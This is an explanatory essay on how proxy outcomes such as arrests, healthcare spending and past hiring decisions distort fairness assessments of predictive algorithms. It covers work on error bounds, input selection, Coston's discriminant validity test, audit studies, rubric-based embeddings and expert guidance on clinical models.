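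Fawkes and colleagues examined 14 datasets that researchers commonly use to test fairness methods. They judged that 69% had a proxy problem and 61% had all three problems. They trained three types of model on each dataset to satisfy various fairness criteria, and calculated how badly the models could violate those criteria under different amounts of error. Demographic parity was the most robust to error, followed by criteria based on false positive and false negative rates, and then by criteria based on the share of correct predictions among flagged or unflagged people.

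Demographic parity doesn't use the outcome, so errors in the outcome can't affect it. The share of correct flags is vulnerable to these errors because often few people are flagged. If a tool flags 10% of a group and the proxy is wrong for 5% of the group, all the errors could be among the flagged people, and the share of correct flags could be off by 50 percentage points.

Combining problems widens the bounds further. For a model of income that satisfied error-rate parity on the recorded data, Fawkes and colleagues allowed the proxy to be wrong for 5% of people and another 5% of the population to be missing. The true violation could then be as large as the metric allows, so an assessor can't determine from the data whether the model is fair.

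An assessor can narrow the bounds by assuming more, but Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions can make this "dangerously misleading". When they assumed that, within each racial group in the COMPAS data, a reoffender's chance of getting caught did not depend on any other characteristic, the bounds on the false negative rate shrank to a single number. That precision depends on a doubtful assumption, since the Tennessee figures show that the chance of arrest can double from one city to another. Fawkes and colleagues advise assessors to start with as few assumptions as possible, then add them one at a time to see which ones drive the result.

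### When a model should ignore an input

Proxy error also affects which inputs developers should give a model. They usually include every input that improves its predictions, but Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that this can backfire when the model learns from a proxy. Their main example is the defendant's neighbourhood.

Suppose two men have two past arrests each. One lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood where one in five offences leads to an arrest, and the other lives in a neighbourhood where one in ten does. The first man has probably committed about 10 offences and the second about 20. Past behaviour is only a partial guide to the future, so suppose that over the next few years the first man commits 13 offences and the second 17. At the same arrest rates, the first can expect 2.6 arrests and the second 1.7.

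A model that predicts arrests, and whose inputs include the neighbourhood, will give the first man the higher score. That is correct for arrests, even though he will commit fewer crimes. A model that uses only the number of past arrests will score the two men equally, which is still wrong as a prediction of crime, but less so.

The general rule is to leave out an input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it is positively correlated with the proxy and negatively correlated with the target, or the reverse. Let K be the average covariance between the input and the proxy among such people, K\* the same for the target, and V the average variance of the input. If the model's prediction is linear in the input, the theorem of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues gives

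change in squared error on the target = (K² − 2 × K × K\*) / V

A positive result means that adding the input makes predictions of the target worse. If K and K\* have opposite signs, or K\* is zero, the result is always positive. The formula also implies that the input helps only if K\* has the same sign as K and is more than half as large. Neighbourhood should therefore be left out of the model if it is strongly related to arrest but only weakly related to crime.

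The rule doesn't always favour the group that police arrest more. If people in Memphis and Nashville behave alike, a Memphis resident with two past arrests has probably committed more offences than a Nashville resident with two, but is less likely to be arrested for the next one. The signs are opposite again, so a developer should leave out the city. This would raise the scores of Memphis residents, many of whom are Black.

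Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried the rule on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. They trained one model on age and number of past arrests, and another on those plus whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Because nobody knows who reoffended, they simulated offending under a range of assumptions about how it relates to the district. The simpler model predicted crime better when people arrested in heavily policed districts were assumed to be less likely to reoffend than otherwise similar people, and the model with the district did better when they were assumed to be sufficiently more likely to. Arrest data can't show which assumption is true, and police may well patrol some districts heavily because more crime happens there.

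Health data allow a firmer test because they include a measure closer to the target. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the synthetic patient records from the study of the care management algorithm to train two models to predict spending. One had 150 inputs, and the other had 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and more Black patients. The developers of a spending model could have made it fairer without changing the outcome it predicted, though the comparison still relies on doctors having diagnosed the conditions.

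Leaving out inputs one by one is harder when the input is text, such as an application letter. Models usually turn text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and no single number corresponds to something a developer could remove. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) reports that embeddings still carried information about gender after the researchers had removed explicit mentions of it. The paper proposes having experts write a list of criteria related to the target, and giving the model only a text's ratings on those criteria. This follows the rule without measuring K\*, but it works only if the criteria relate to the target and not just to the proxy.

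## Testing whether a model predicts race better than the intended outcome

An assessor who can't observe the target outcome can still ask what else a score might be measuring. Psychologists developed ways to do this well before algorithms were audited, because they can't observe anxiety or intelligence directly either. In their terms, a construct is the quality a test is meant to measure, and construct validity is the degree to which the test, or a predictive model, captures it.

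*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) says researchers need construct validity whenever no available outcome is good enough to settle whether a test works. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores rise with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. If the scores correlate strongly with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with the students' social class or career aims, ambition becomes a poor explanation.

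Discriminant validity is the part of construct validity that requires a measure not to capture something else. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, point out that a test can fail because it correlates too highly with a test of a different quality. Their classic example is an early test of social intelligence. Its questions on sense of humour correlated at 0.31 with its questions on recognising people's mental states, but at 0.48 with the comprehension questions in a test of general mental alertness. The test therefore gave little sign of measuring social intelligence separately from ordinary intelligence.

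A measure can legitimately correlate to some extent with a trait it isn't meant to measure. Designers of intelligence tests choose questions partly because older children do better on them, but Cronbach and Meehl would still be suspicious of a question that had a correlation of 0.95 with age. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply these ideas to algorithms. Their general rule is that two measures should correlate only as far as the things they measure are related. In the United States, for example, a measure of socioeconomic status should correlate with race because of historical inequalities. If it didn't, or if it correlated perfectly with gender, something would be wrong with it.

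### How this differs from a fairness metric

A test of discriminant validity checks whether a model's score is more closely related to race than to success or need. A fairness metric instead compares groups on one outcome. The two can give different results. For example, random scores satisfy demographic parity and error-rate parity even though they measure nothing, and a perfect measure of need can fail demographic parity.

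In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) regard validity as a prerequisite for fairness, because equal error rates mean little if the model predicts the wrong outcome. They suggest that developers write down what they would ask an oracle who could see the future and compare it with the outcomes in their data. Staff on a child welfare hotline might ask whether a child will suffer harm in the next year. The data may only show whether somebody called the hotline about the child again, which is more likely for poor families and families of colour than for other families at the same level of risk.

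Jacobs and Wallach also separate disputes about measurement from disputes about values. They treat the argument over COMPAS as a dispute about values, because ProPublica and Northpointe had different ideas of what fairness is. More data couldn't have settled that disagreement. Whether re-arrest measures crime is a question about measurement, which evidence can help to answer.

The evidence has to come from something other than similar tools, though. COMPAS scores would probably correlate with the scores of other tools trained on arrests, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that such agreement gives a false sense of security. Campbell and Fiske describe the same problem in a study of schoolchildren, where two traits measured by the same method correlated far more strongly than one trait measured by two methods. The children's ratings of each other's courtesy and honesty had a correlation of 0.74,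 while their courtesy ratings had a correlation of only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

### How Coston's test works

In the 2026 paper *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston turns discriminant validity into a statistical test. The assessor chooses one or more permissible outcomes, which are acceptable stand-ins for the target, and an impermissible outcome, such as race, that the score is not supposed to predict. The target need not be observed. A valid score may still predict race to some extent, because race and the target may be related, so the test checks only whether the score predicts the permissible outcomes better.

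The assessor can't compare the raw scores with each outcome directly. A model trained to predict above-median grades gives probabilities around 50%, which would look badly wrong as predictions of whether someone is white in a group that is 93% white. Coston therefore recalibrates the score separately for each outcome, using data set aside for the purpose:

probability of the outcome = 1 / (1 + exp(A × score + B))

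The values of A and B are chosen afresh for each outcome to fit the data as well as possible. The assessor then calculates a loss for each person and outcome. With log loss, the usual choice, this is

loss = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

If the recalibrated model gives an applicant an 80% chance of passing the bar exam, the loss is 0.22 if she passes and 1.61 if she fails.

When there is one permissible outcome, the assessor takes the model's loss on the impermissible outcome for each person and subtracts its loss on the permissible one. A positive difference means the model predicted the permissible outcome better for that person. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test then ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and tests whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones by more than chance would explain.

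When there are several permissible outcomes, the assessor ranks each person's losses from lowest to highest. Suppose an applicant's losses are 0.1 for bar passage, 0.5 for first-year grades, 0.6 for final grades and 0.9 for gender. Gender then has rank 4, the worst. If the model predicted all four outcomes equally well, gender's average rank across applicants would be about 2.5. To test whether a higher average could be due to chance, the assessor shuffles each person's losses among the four outcomes many times and recalculates the average each time. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that give an average at least as high as the real one.

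A small p-value gives the result "discriminant", which is a pass. Anything else gives "indiscriminant", which is inconclusive, although it sounds like a fail. The procedure limits the chance of passing a bad model to 5%, but doesn't limit the chance of missing a good one. Suppose an assessor tests 100 models, and 50 of them predict race at least as well as the permissible outcomes. The test passes two or three of these 50 bad models. If the sample is small, it might also miss 30 of the 50 good ones. About 78 models then have an inconclusive result, including 30 good ones.

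After an inconclusive result, Coston advises collecting more data if possible, and then reconsidering the outcome and the task. Repeatedly adjusting the model until it passes would defeat the purpose of the test, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. When an assessor plans several tests, Coston uses Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, then compares each larger p-value with a looser threshold. It stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

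### Law school admissions

Coston imagines a law school that wants to admit students who will do well. The model uses undergraduate grades and the score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam, to predict whether a student's first-year grades will be above the median. The permissible outcomes are first-year grades, grades at graduation and bar passage, and the impermissible ones are race (white or non-white) and gender.

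The AUC, the ranking measure from the COMPAS dispute, is the chance that a random person with an outcome scores higher than a random person without it, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The standard model had an AUC of 0.63 for first-year grades, the outcome it was trained on, and 0.89 for race. Race was the best-predicted of the four outcomes for 91% of people, and the p-value was close to 1. For gender, the AUC was 0.50 and the model passed easily.

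Coston also tried two models with adversarial training, a common method for removing information about a protected attribute. The main model converts each applicant's inputs into an intermediate set of numbers, and a second model, the adversary, is trained to predict the applicant's race or gender from them. Training rewards the main model when the adversary fails. Neither version passed the test for race, even the one with a race adversary, but both passed the test for gender.

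Training the model on bar passage instead gave an AUC for race of 0.90, almost the same as before. The model has only two inputs, both measures of academic performance, so it probably ranks applicants in much the same order whichever outcome it learns from.

### COMPAS

For COMPAS, Coston used re-arrest within two years as the permissible outcome, while stressing that it is a poor measure of crime. The two impermissible outcomes were being Black and being under 25. The age outcome was included to check whether the scores do more than pick out young defendants.

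COMPAS did not pass on age, where the p-value was close to 1, and narrowly missed passing on race. Because there were two tests, the smaller p-value had to be at most 0.025, and the p-value for race was 0.0255. If Coston had tested race alone, the threshold would have been 0.05 and COMPAS would have passed. The paper's appendix lists race as a pass in its separate comparisons. A result this close is weak evidence either way, and it may not hold for everyone COMPAS scores because the sample covers only defendants whom judges released.

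### How much of this comes from base rates

According to Coston's paper, recalibration stops differences in base rates from distorting the comparison. A simple check that is not in the paper suggests that recalibration removes one distortion but introduces another.

Imagine a model that knows nothing about anyone and gives every person the same probability, equal to the share p of people who have the outcome. Its average log loss is

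−p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

Always predicting the base rate gives a log loss of 0.69 for an outcome that splits people evenly and about 0.25 for a trait that splits them 93 to 7. Race therefore starts with a much lower loss than grades, before the model has learned anything. Recalibration can reach this baseline loss for any outcome by setting A to zero and using B to match the base rate.

| Outcome | Share of people with it | Log loss of a constant forecast | AUC of the standard model or COMPAS |
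|---|---|---|---|
| First-year grades above median | 50% | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Final grades above median | 50% | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Passed the bar | about 91% | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| White | 93% | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Gender | about 56% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| High family income | 8% | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Re-arrested (COMPAS) | 45% | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Under 25 (COMPAS) | about 22% | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Black (COMPAS) | 51% | 0.69 | 0.68 |

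The COMPAS figures for re-arrest and race come from *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021). The bar passage figure combines the survey's pass rates (92.1% for white students and 72.3% for non-white students) with the racial make-up of Coston's data. The gender and age shares are estimates from the accuracy figures in Coston's paper.

A model that gave every applicant the same forecast for each outcome would predict race best for every white applicant (93% of people) and worst for every non-white applicant (7%). Coston's model predicted race best for 91% of people and worst for 5%, so the ranks barely distinguish it from constant forecasts. The ranks also depend on which version of the data an assessor uses. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* reports that the usual version is 84% white, while Coston's was missing some records, particularly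 for non-white applicants. At 84%, race would be split more evenly than bar passage, and constant forecasts would predict it best for only about 7% of people.

Coston's own results for family income show the problem. The model barely distinguished applicants with high family incomes from the rest, with an AUC of 0.54, but it did not pass the test for income either. Its loss was lower for income than for grades for 92% of people, the same as the share of people without high incomes.

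The AUC doesn't depend on base rates, so it provides separate evidence. It supports Coston's conclusion about race for the standard model, whose AUC of 0.89 for race is well above its AUCs for grades and bar passage. The real relationship between race and success doesn't seem strong enough to explain this. Given the survey's pass rates, knowing exactly which students would pass the bar, and nothing else, would predict race with an AUC of 0.60. If passing reflects an underlying ability that follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, knowing each student's ability would raise this to about 0.72. By Jacobs and Wallach's rule, the model is too closely related to race.

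The result for the model trained against a race adversary is much weaker evidence. Its AUC was 0.64 for race, compared with 0.60 for first-year grades, 0.62 for final grades and 0.65 for bar passage. Adversarial training had therefore removed much of the model's ability to predict race, but the p-value stayed close to 1, so an assessor who looked only at the test would conclude that the training had no effect. The model still predicted race about as well as success, and there is no good case for passing it.

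The model's pass on gender is sound, because its AUC of 0.50 shows that it doesn't predict gender. The rank test alone doesn't show this, since constant forecasts would pass it too. With constant forecasts, bar passage would be the best-predicted outcome for most people, which would put gender in second or fourth place and give it an average rank of about 2.8.

For COMPAS, the base rates account for the result on age. A constant forecast of being under 25 has a loss about 0.17 lower than a constant forecast of re-arrest. With the COMPAS scores, the difference was 0.14, so the scores improved predictions of re-arrest slightly more than predictions of age. Some of Coston's concern is still justified, because COMPAS picks out young defendants almost as well as it picks out those whom police re-arrest (AUCs of 0.69 and 0.70). The result on race doesn't need this correction, since close to half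 of the defendants were re-arrested and close to half are Black.

An assessor could reduce the problem by subtracting a constant forecast's loss from the model's loss on each outcome before comparing them. In a version of the law school test with one permissible outcome, above-median grades, the standard model's average loss was 0.50 lower for race than for grades. A constant forecast's loss is already 0.44 lower for race, so the subtraction leaves a difference of only about 0.06. The model still predicts race better by this measure, even though its loss on race had less room to fall.

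### Why a model can pass on a badly entangled proxy

Even with a correction for base rates, the test would check only whether the model predicts the permissible outcome better than it predicts race. A model could therefore pass when the permissible outcome is a poor measure of the target.

Suppose 40 out of 100 people in each of two groups reoffend. Police arrest 32 of the reoffenders in group a and 16 in group b, and nobody else. A model that predicts these arrests perfectly has an AUC of 1 for arrest and only 0.58 for group membership, so it easily passes the test. But it treats 24 reoffenders in group b as safe, compared with 8 in group a. Although the proxy depends heavily on group, a model that predicts it more accurately passes by a wider margin.

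Coston acknowledges that a model could pass the test while predicting a poor proxy, and presents the test as one check among several. Adding more permissible outcomes helps only if they don't share the proxy's fault. Re-arrest, reconviction and a return to jail all depend on whom the police catch, so a model could predict all three better than it predicts race and still be unfair when judged against the crimes people actually commit.

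The test would be more informative if the assessor had a sounder outcome to use as the intended one and treated the suspect proxy as the impermissible one. For the care management algorithm, the assessor would check whether the scores predicted illness better than they predicted spending, using cut-offs that put the same share of patients in the "very ill" and "very expensive" categories.

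## When the recorded outcome is a past human decision: hiring and admissions

In hiring and admissions, the recorded outcome is usually a past decision by the institution under assessment, such as which applicants its recruiters chose. When an assessor checks a court's risk score against arrests, by contrast, the record comes from the police rather than the court. An assessor who checks a screening tool against recruiters' past choices measures how well the tool imitates the recruiters. If the recruiters discriminated, a tool that discriminates in the same way looks accurate.

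Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a college, and 40 of each are good enough for an interview. The selection panel interviews all 40 of the men but only 30 of the women. One computer program copies the panel's decisions exactly, and another picks all 80 good applicants.

| | Program that copies the panel | Program that picks all good applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel | 200/200 = 100% | 190/200 = 95% |
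| Measured false positive rate, men | 0/60 = 0% | 0/60 = 0% |
| Measured false positive rate, women | 0/70 = 0% | 10/70 = 14% |
| Good women turned away | 10 | 0 |

The program that copies the panel has perfect accuracy, so it passes error-rate parity. The fair program is scored as making ten mistakes, all of which seem to favour women. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that bias in historical data can pass into a model in this way "with a false claim of fairness".

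### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to do the first screening of applicants. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school had both the program and its human assessors grade the 1979 applicants, and the two agreed 90 to 95% of the time. Administrators took this agreement as proof that the program could replace the assessors, and by 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening.

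The program inferred race from names and places of birth. An applicant could lose 15 points for a non-European name, and women lost three points on average. Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in *A blot on the profession*, wrote that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. They stressed that the program was "merely reflecting" bias already in the system. If Franglen had removed the deductions, the program's results would probably have matched the assessors' less often, which would have counted as worse performance in the 1979 comparison.

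Comparing St George's with other medical schools would not have exposed the problem either. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. The national application form didn't ask about race, so nobody could easily compare success rates by race. The Commission for Racial Equality, which investigated after two lecturers complained in 1986, could prove discrimination because the deductions were written into the program.

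### How an audit study supplies a better outcome

Most employers' records contain no such written rule, and a gap in hiring rates could reflect a real difference between the applicants. In an audit study, researchers rule out that explanation by inventing equally qualified applicants, varying a protected trait such as race or age, and recording how employers respond.

*Beyond unconscious bias* (Sanders, Raju and Emmanuel, 2025) describes a small British study from the early 1990s. Two doctors, Esmail and Everington, sent pairs of equivalent CVs to hospitals advertising 23 junior posts, one under an English name and one under an Asian name. Hospitals shortlisted both candidates for six posts and neither for 11. For the other six, they shortlisted only the candidate with the English name. If names made no difference, all six decisions would favour the same name about 3% of the time.

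In the earlier formula for the recorded rate, p is the share of a group that deserves to be selected. An audit study makes p the same for both groups, so any gap beyond chance must come from s or f, meaning that employers treated equally good applicants differently. An assessor can therefore use the study to estimate how many decisions were discriminatory, but usually can't identify which ones.

### Testing a common repair on audit data

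In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2025) used audit data to test a popular way of making hiring tools fairer. The data came from an experiment that Neumark, Burn and Button (2015) describe in *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?* The experimenters sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities, for work in retail sales, administration, cleaning and security. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30, but 14% of those aged about 50 or 65.

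Sariola and colleagues trained two standard models, a random forest and a neural network, to predict callbacks from features such as age group, typing speed, Spanish and volunteering. They counted applicants with the top 16% of each model's scores as selected, to match the employers' overall callback rate. They measured fairness as the false positive rate for younger applicants minus the rate for older ones, so a positive gap means the model favours younger applicants. Without repair, the random forest's gap was 3.8 percentage points.

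The popular repair equalises callback rates in the training data. The researchers randomly deleted older applicants without a callback until both age groups had the same rate. On the full data, this would mean deleting about 6,300 of 21,945 such applicants. When they tested the resulting random forest against employers' real decisions, it seemed to have overcorrected, favouring older applicants by 3.1 points.

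They then tested it against decisions they had tried to correct. To choose which decisions to change, they estimated how much each applicant's age mattered. For example, if a model predicts that an applicant with a given résumé has a 25% chance of a callback at age 30 and a 15% chance at 50, the estimated advantage of being younger is 10 percentage points. They changed callbacks to rejections for the younger applicants with the largest advantage, and changed an equal number of older applicants' rejections to callbacks, until the two groups' callback rates matched. Based on the published counts, this requires about 408 changes in each group, or 2% of all decisions.

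The table gives the random forest's gap in percentage points. For the last column, the researchers removed older applicants with callbacks until the difference in callback rates had roughly doubled.

| Training data | Decisions used for the test | Original data | Discrimination doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callback rates equalised | Employers' own | −3.1 | −3.8 |
| Callback rates equalised | Corrected | 4.2 | 13.3 |
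| Decisions corrected | Corrected | 1.7 | 4.9 |

The model trained on equalised data still favoured younger applicants when measured against the corrected decisions. The paper's headline disparity of about 10% is the neural network's gap of 9.5 points, and the random forest's gap was less than half that. Training on corrected decisions produced a smaller gap but lowered the AUC by about one percentage point.

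Equalising the rates probably fails because deleting rejected older applicants raises the group's recorded success rate without correcting any wrong rejections. An older applicant whom an employer wrongly rejected either stays in the data as a rejection or is removed, so a model can still learn employers' preferences about which older applicants to call back.

### How far to trust the size of the effect

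The gap reportedly moved 7.3 points, from −3.1 to 4.2, but the published counts don't seem to allow a shift that large. If only the test decisions change, the model selects the same people before and after the correction. Changing 408 decisions in each group could then move the gap by at most 5.5 points, even if the model had selected all 816 of those people. Either the correction changed more decisions than the description implies, or something else differed between the two tests.

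The printed algorithm also seems to contain a mistake. To find older applicants who lost a callback because of their age, it should pick those whose predicted chances would have risen most had they been younger, but it picks those whose chances would have risen least. These applicants often have high predicted chances at their real age, so the model is likely to have selected them. Relabelling them as deserving a callback removes false positives from the older group, which widens the measured gap. Sariola and colleagues have published their code, so others can check whether it makes the same mistake.

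Even with a sound algorithm, the last row of the table would overstate how well the method works, because the same procedure corrected both the training decisions and the test decisions. The models also predicted callbacks poorly, with AUCs of about 0.58 and 0.59, so the results may not apply to a tool an employer would want to use.

Discrimination may also not explain the whole callback gap. Neumark and colleagues found robust evidence of discrimination against older women, but considerably less against older men once they had corrected for possible biases in the experiment. Their paper *Experimental Age Discrimination Evidence and the Heckman Critique* (2016) discusses one of these biases, which arises if older workers vary more in qualities that a résumé doesn't show. If employers call back only people who are probably outstanding, the more varied group should get more callbacks, because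 it contains more outstanding people even when the groups are equally good on average. If employers want only basic competence, the more varied group should get fewer. Sariola and colleagues treat the whole gap as discrimination, for men and women alike.

This assumption is a bigger problem in their last experiment, which imitates ordinary hiring data. They removed applicants until 90% of the younger group and 10% of the older group listed Spanish, a skill that raised the chance of a callback. The neural network with equalised training data then appeared to favour older applicants by 11 points when tested on employers' decisions, and younger ones by 27 points when tested on corrected decisions. But if Spanish is useful in these jobs, the younger group was now better qualified, and there was no longer a good reason to correct the decisions until callback rates were equal.

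### How a model inherits bias from past scores

Sariola and colleagues try to correct the past decisions, whereas *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* leaves them unchanged and restricts what the model can learn from them. Its researchers used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as the truth and then added bias, raising men's scores by an average of b points and lowering women's by the same amount, with b between 0 and 2.5.

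To measure a model's bias, they ran an audit study on the model itself. Language models rewrote each application in a male and a female version, changing names, pronouns, titles and details such as membership of a sorority. The model's bias is its average prediction for the male versions minus its average prediction for the female versions. The researchers prove that

bias after training on the biased scores = bias after training on the true scores + 2b × g

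Here g is the increase in the probability that the applicant is a man, estimated from the model's inputs alone, when the female version is switched to the male version. If the inputs contain no information about gender, g is 0 and the model inherits none of the added bias. If gender can be predicted perfectly from them, g is 1 and the model inherits all of it. The formula assumes that the bias in the scores depends only on the applicant's gender.

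With ordinary text embeddings, g was 0.91, so when b is 1 and the scores favour men by 2 points, the model's predictions reproduce 1.82 of those points. At b = 2.5, a policy of admitting the 20% of applicants with the highest predictions admitted almost no women.

### Bias from an unbiased outcome

The first term on the right of the formula can differ from zero. When trained on the officers' original scores, the model rated the male versions 0.64 points lower than the female ones, give or take 0.56. The officers themselves don't seem to have favoured women. Among applicants with similar qualifications, they gave men scores 0.17 points higher, which could be due to chance.

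The researchers' explanation is that the embeddings miss something relevant. Suppose women do more public service, the officers reward it, and the embeddings capture it badly. A model can then predict scores better by giving credit for signs that the applicant is a woman. For a linear model, the bias is the sum, over all the inputs, of

(average change in the input when the version switches from female to male) × (the model's weight on that input)

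so bias can arise whenever an input both responds to gender cues and helps to predict the score. The same mechanism might explain a well-known Amazon hiring tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's", which people usually blame on biased hiring data. An assessor who finds that a model treats male and female versions differently therefore can't conclude that the past decisions were biased.

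### Scoring applications on stated criteria

As a remedy, the researchers propose replacing the embeddings with ratings on a rubric, the expert-written list of criteria described earlier. They wrote 396 items with the admissions staff, 335 based on transcripts (such as grades in particular courses) and the rest on recommendation letters, essays and résumés. A language model rated every application on every item.

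The rubric ratings revealed far less about gender than the embeddings did. A model predicted an applicant's gender with an AUC of 0.62 from the rubric ratings and 0.996 from the embeddings. Removing explicit gender cues from the text before embedding it reduced the embeddings' AUC only to 0.81.

Models trained on the rubric showed almost no bias between male and female versions, however much bias the researchers had added to the scores. Of the methods compared, they also produced the classes with the best gender balance and the highest original scores. As the added bias grew, the embedding models predicted the biased scores more accurately than the rubric models did, but the original scores less accurately. A developer who chose the model that best matched past decisions would therefore have chosen an embedding model, despite its worse results.

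Two other methods did less well. One removes gender information from the embeddings, much like the adversarial training in the law school example. This pushes admissions towards demographic parity even if one group is better qualified, and it produced weaker classes than the rubric. The other averages the predictions for the male and female versions of each application, so both get the same prediction. But the embedding model slightly favoured women, which had partly made up for merits it didn't capture, so some qualified women lost places when the predictions were averaged.

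Embeddings also predicted whether an applicant was white, with an AUC of 0.92. When the researchers added a racial bias to the scores, the rubric models' choices changed much less than the embedding models' did. The evidence on race is more limited, though, because this test covered only domestic applicants and the researchers didn't create versions of the applications that differed in apparent race.

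### What audit studies and rubrics leave out

Most audit studies of employers measure only callbacks. An invented applicant can't attend an interview or do the job, so the method can't measure discrimination in final offers, pay or promotion. It also can't show whether employers called back the best applicants, only whether they treated similar applications alike.

When the trait is race, researchers usually signal it with a name, which can also suggest social class. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, asked 11,530 people in the United States about 1,000 combinations of first and last names. On average, respondents guessed that people with typically Black or Hispanic names had less education and lower incomes than people with typically white names. Even when told a person's degree, respondents placed people with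 Black names in a lower social class than people with white names, though the gap was much smaller for Ivy League graduates.

Choosing names that suggest a higher social class doesn't fully separate the effect of race from that of class. Highly educated Black mothers more often choose names such as Jalen and Nia, but Gaddis (2017) found that people are less likely to perceive these names as Black. In *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, Butler and Homola use an audit study with many different names to defend the usual practice. The dispute matters most to someone trying to prove racial discrimination. An assessor who only wants to know whether equally qualified applicants had an equal chance can object to a callback gap even if class prejudice explains part of it.

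A model can learn biased weights even when its rubric leaves out gender. In one test, the researchers raised the scores of business, economics and engineering majors, most of whom were men, and lowered everyone else's. The rubric models still treated male and female versions of the same application alike, because changing the name didn't change the major. But the rubric listed those majors, so the models learned to reward them. At high levels of bias, they admitted weaker classes than the embedding models did.

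The rubric's success in the main experiment is also partly to be expected, because the researchers built it from the officers' own scoring guide and then judged it by how well it recovered the officers' scores. They got similar results using the first-year grades of students who enrolled in 2024. Grades are less open to this objection, but they exist only for people the programme admitted. Someone still has to decide what belongs on the rubric and how much each item should count. Admissions officers could reasonably weigh leadership experience differently, for example, as the researchers point out, and officers who undervalue a kind of experience may leave it off the rubric altogether.

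## Tying the assessment to the decision the system informs

Whether a proxy outcome is sound depends on how the score is used. Predicted spending is a poor guide to which patients need a nurse, but a hospital's finance office can use the same predictions to plan next year's budget because it needs to estimate spending.

### Why a fairness result holds for one use

A proxy's quality depends on its purpose, so nobody can check it for entanglement until someone names the target. In the budget forecast, the target and the recorded outcome are the same, so entanglement is impossible. When the hospital uses the same data to allocate nurses, the target is health need, and the proxy is entangled.

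The cost of each error also depends on the decision. Let B be the benefit of acting when a person has the condition and H the harm of acting when they don't. Acting is worthwhile if the probability p of the condition satisfies

p × B > (1 − p) × H, which means p > H / (B + H)

*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes UTICalc, a calculator that estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in feverish young children. It recommends collecting urine by catheter when the risk reaches 2%, and giving antibiotics if the risk is at least 5% once the urine results are in. The 2% threshold makes sense if the benefit of catheterising an infected child is 49 times the harm of catheterising an uninfected one. For antibiotics, the ratio is 19. An assessor who finds a gap in false positive rates therefore needs to know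 whether it means unnecessary catheterisations or unnecessary antibiotics.

Records can also vary in quality by population, as arrest records do between Memphis and Nashville, so a result from one city may not hold across the state.

A fairness result therefore holds for one use context, meaning a particular decision, population, threshold and consequence. Some changes to that context require redoing only part of the assessment. If a score is calibrated at every level in each group, it stays calibrated when the hospital raises its threshold, and the assessor only has to recalculate the error rates. But if the target changes, the assessor has to recheck the outcome and every metric that uses it.

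### What expert panels recommend

Two American panels on health algorithms have endorsed much of this argument. *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)* (Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, 2024) sets out 31 items on when clinical models should use race and how to check those models. Its panel of 14 experts, from fields including medicine, statistics, ethics and law, held five video meetings between November 2020 and November 2021. They voted anonymously on each item, discussed it, and voted again if they had revised it. Each item needed support from at least 75% of voters. Two patient focus groups also gave their views.

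GUIDE distinguishes bias from fairness. A model is biased if its predictions are less accurate for some racial groups, and a decision is unfair if it systematically favours one group. GUIDE also distinguishes shared decisions from rationing. A man deciding with his doctor whether to have a prostate biopsy can be harmed by an estimate that is too high or too low, so he wants the most accurate one. A patient waiting for a kidney wants whichever estimate moves them up the list. The panel mainly asks that models used for shared decisions be accurate for each group, but for rationing it also considers who gets the resource.

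The panel's diabetes example shows why both questions matter. A model that left out race underestimated Black patients' risk of developing diabetes, which could mislead a patient deciding about treatment. If a lifestyle programme took the quarter of patients with the highest predicted risk, Black patients would make up 31% of those selected using this model, but 51% using a model that included race.

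GUIDE recommends comparing groups on calibration and AUC rather than on error rates. Ladin and colleagues support this with a simulation of two million patients, in which the model matched the process that generated the data. The outcome occurred in 7.1% of one group and 13.0% of the other. At a threshold of 10%, the model flagged 42% of the people who had the outcome in the first group and 78% in the second. An assessor who looked only at these rates might try to fix the model even though it was already correct.

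In the simulation, however, the recorded outcome was the true one. With an entangled proxy, a perfectly calibrated score can be unfair, as in the earlier example of the 0.45 score. Ladin and colleagues warn that the usual performance measures can't detect label bias. In one item, they ask developers to check that the outcome is "similarly informative" across racial groups and "well suited to the decision". They don't explain how to do this in the item, but their paper refers readers to the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a 2021 guide by Obermeyer and others.

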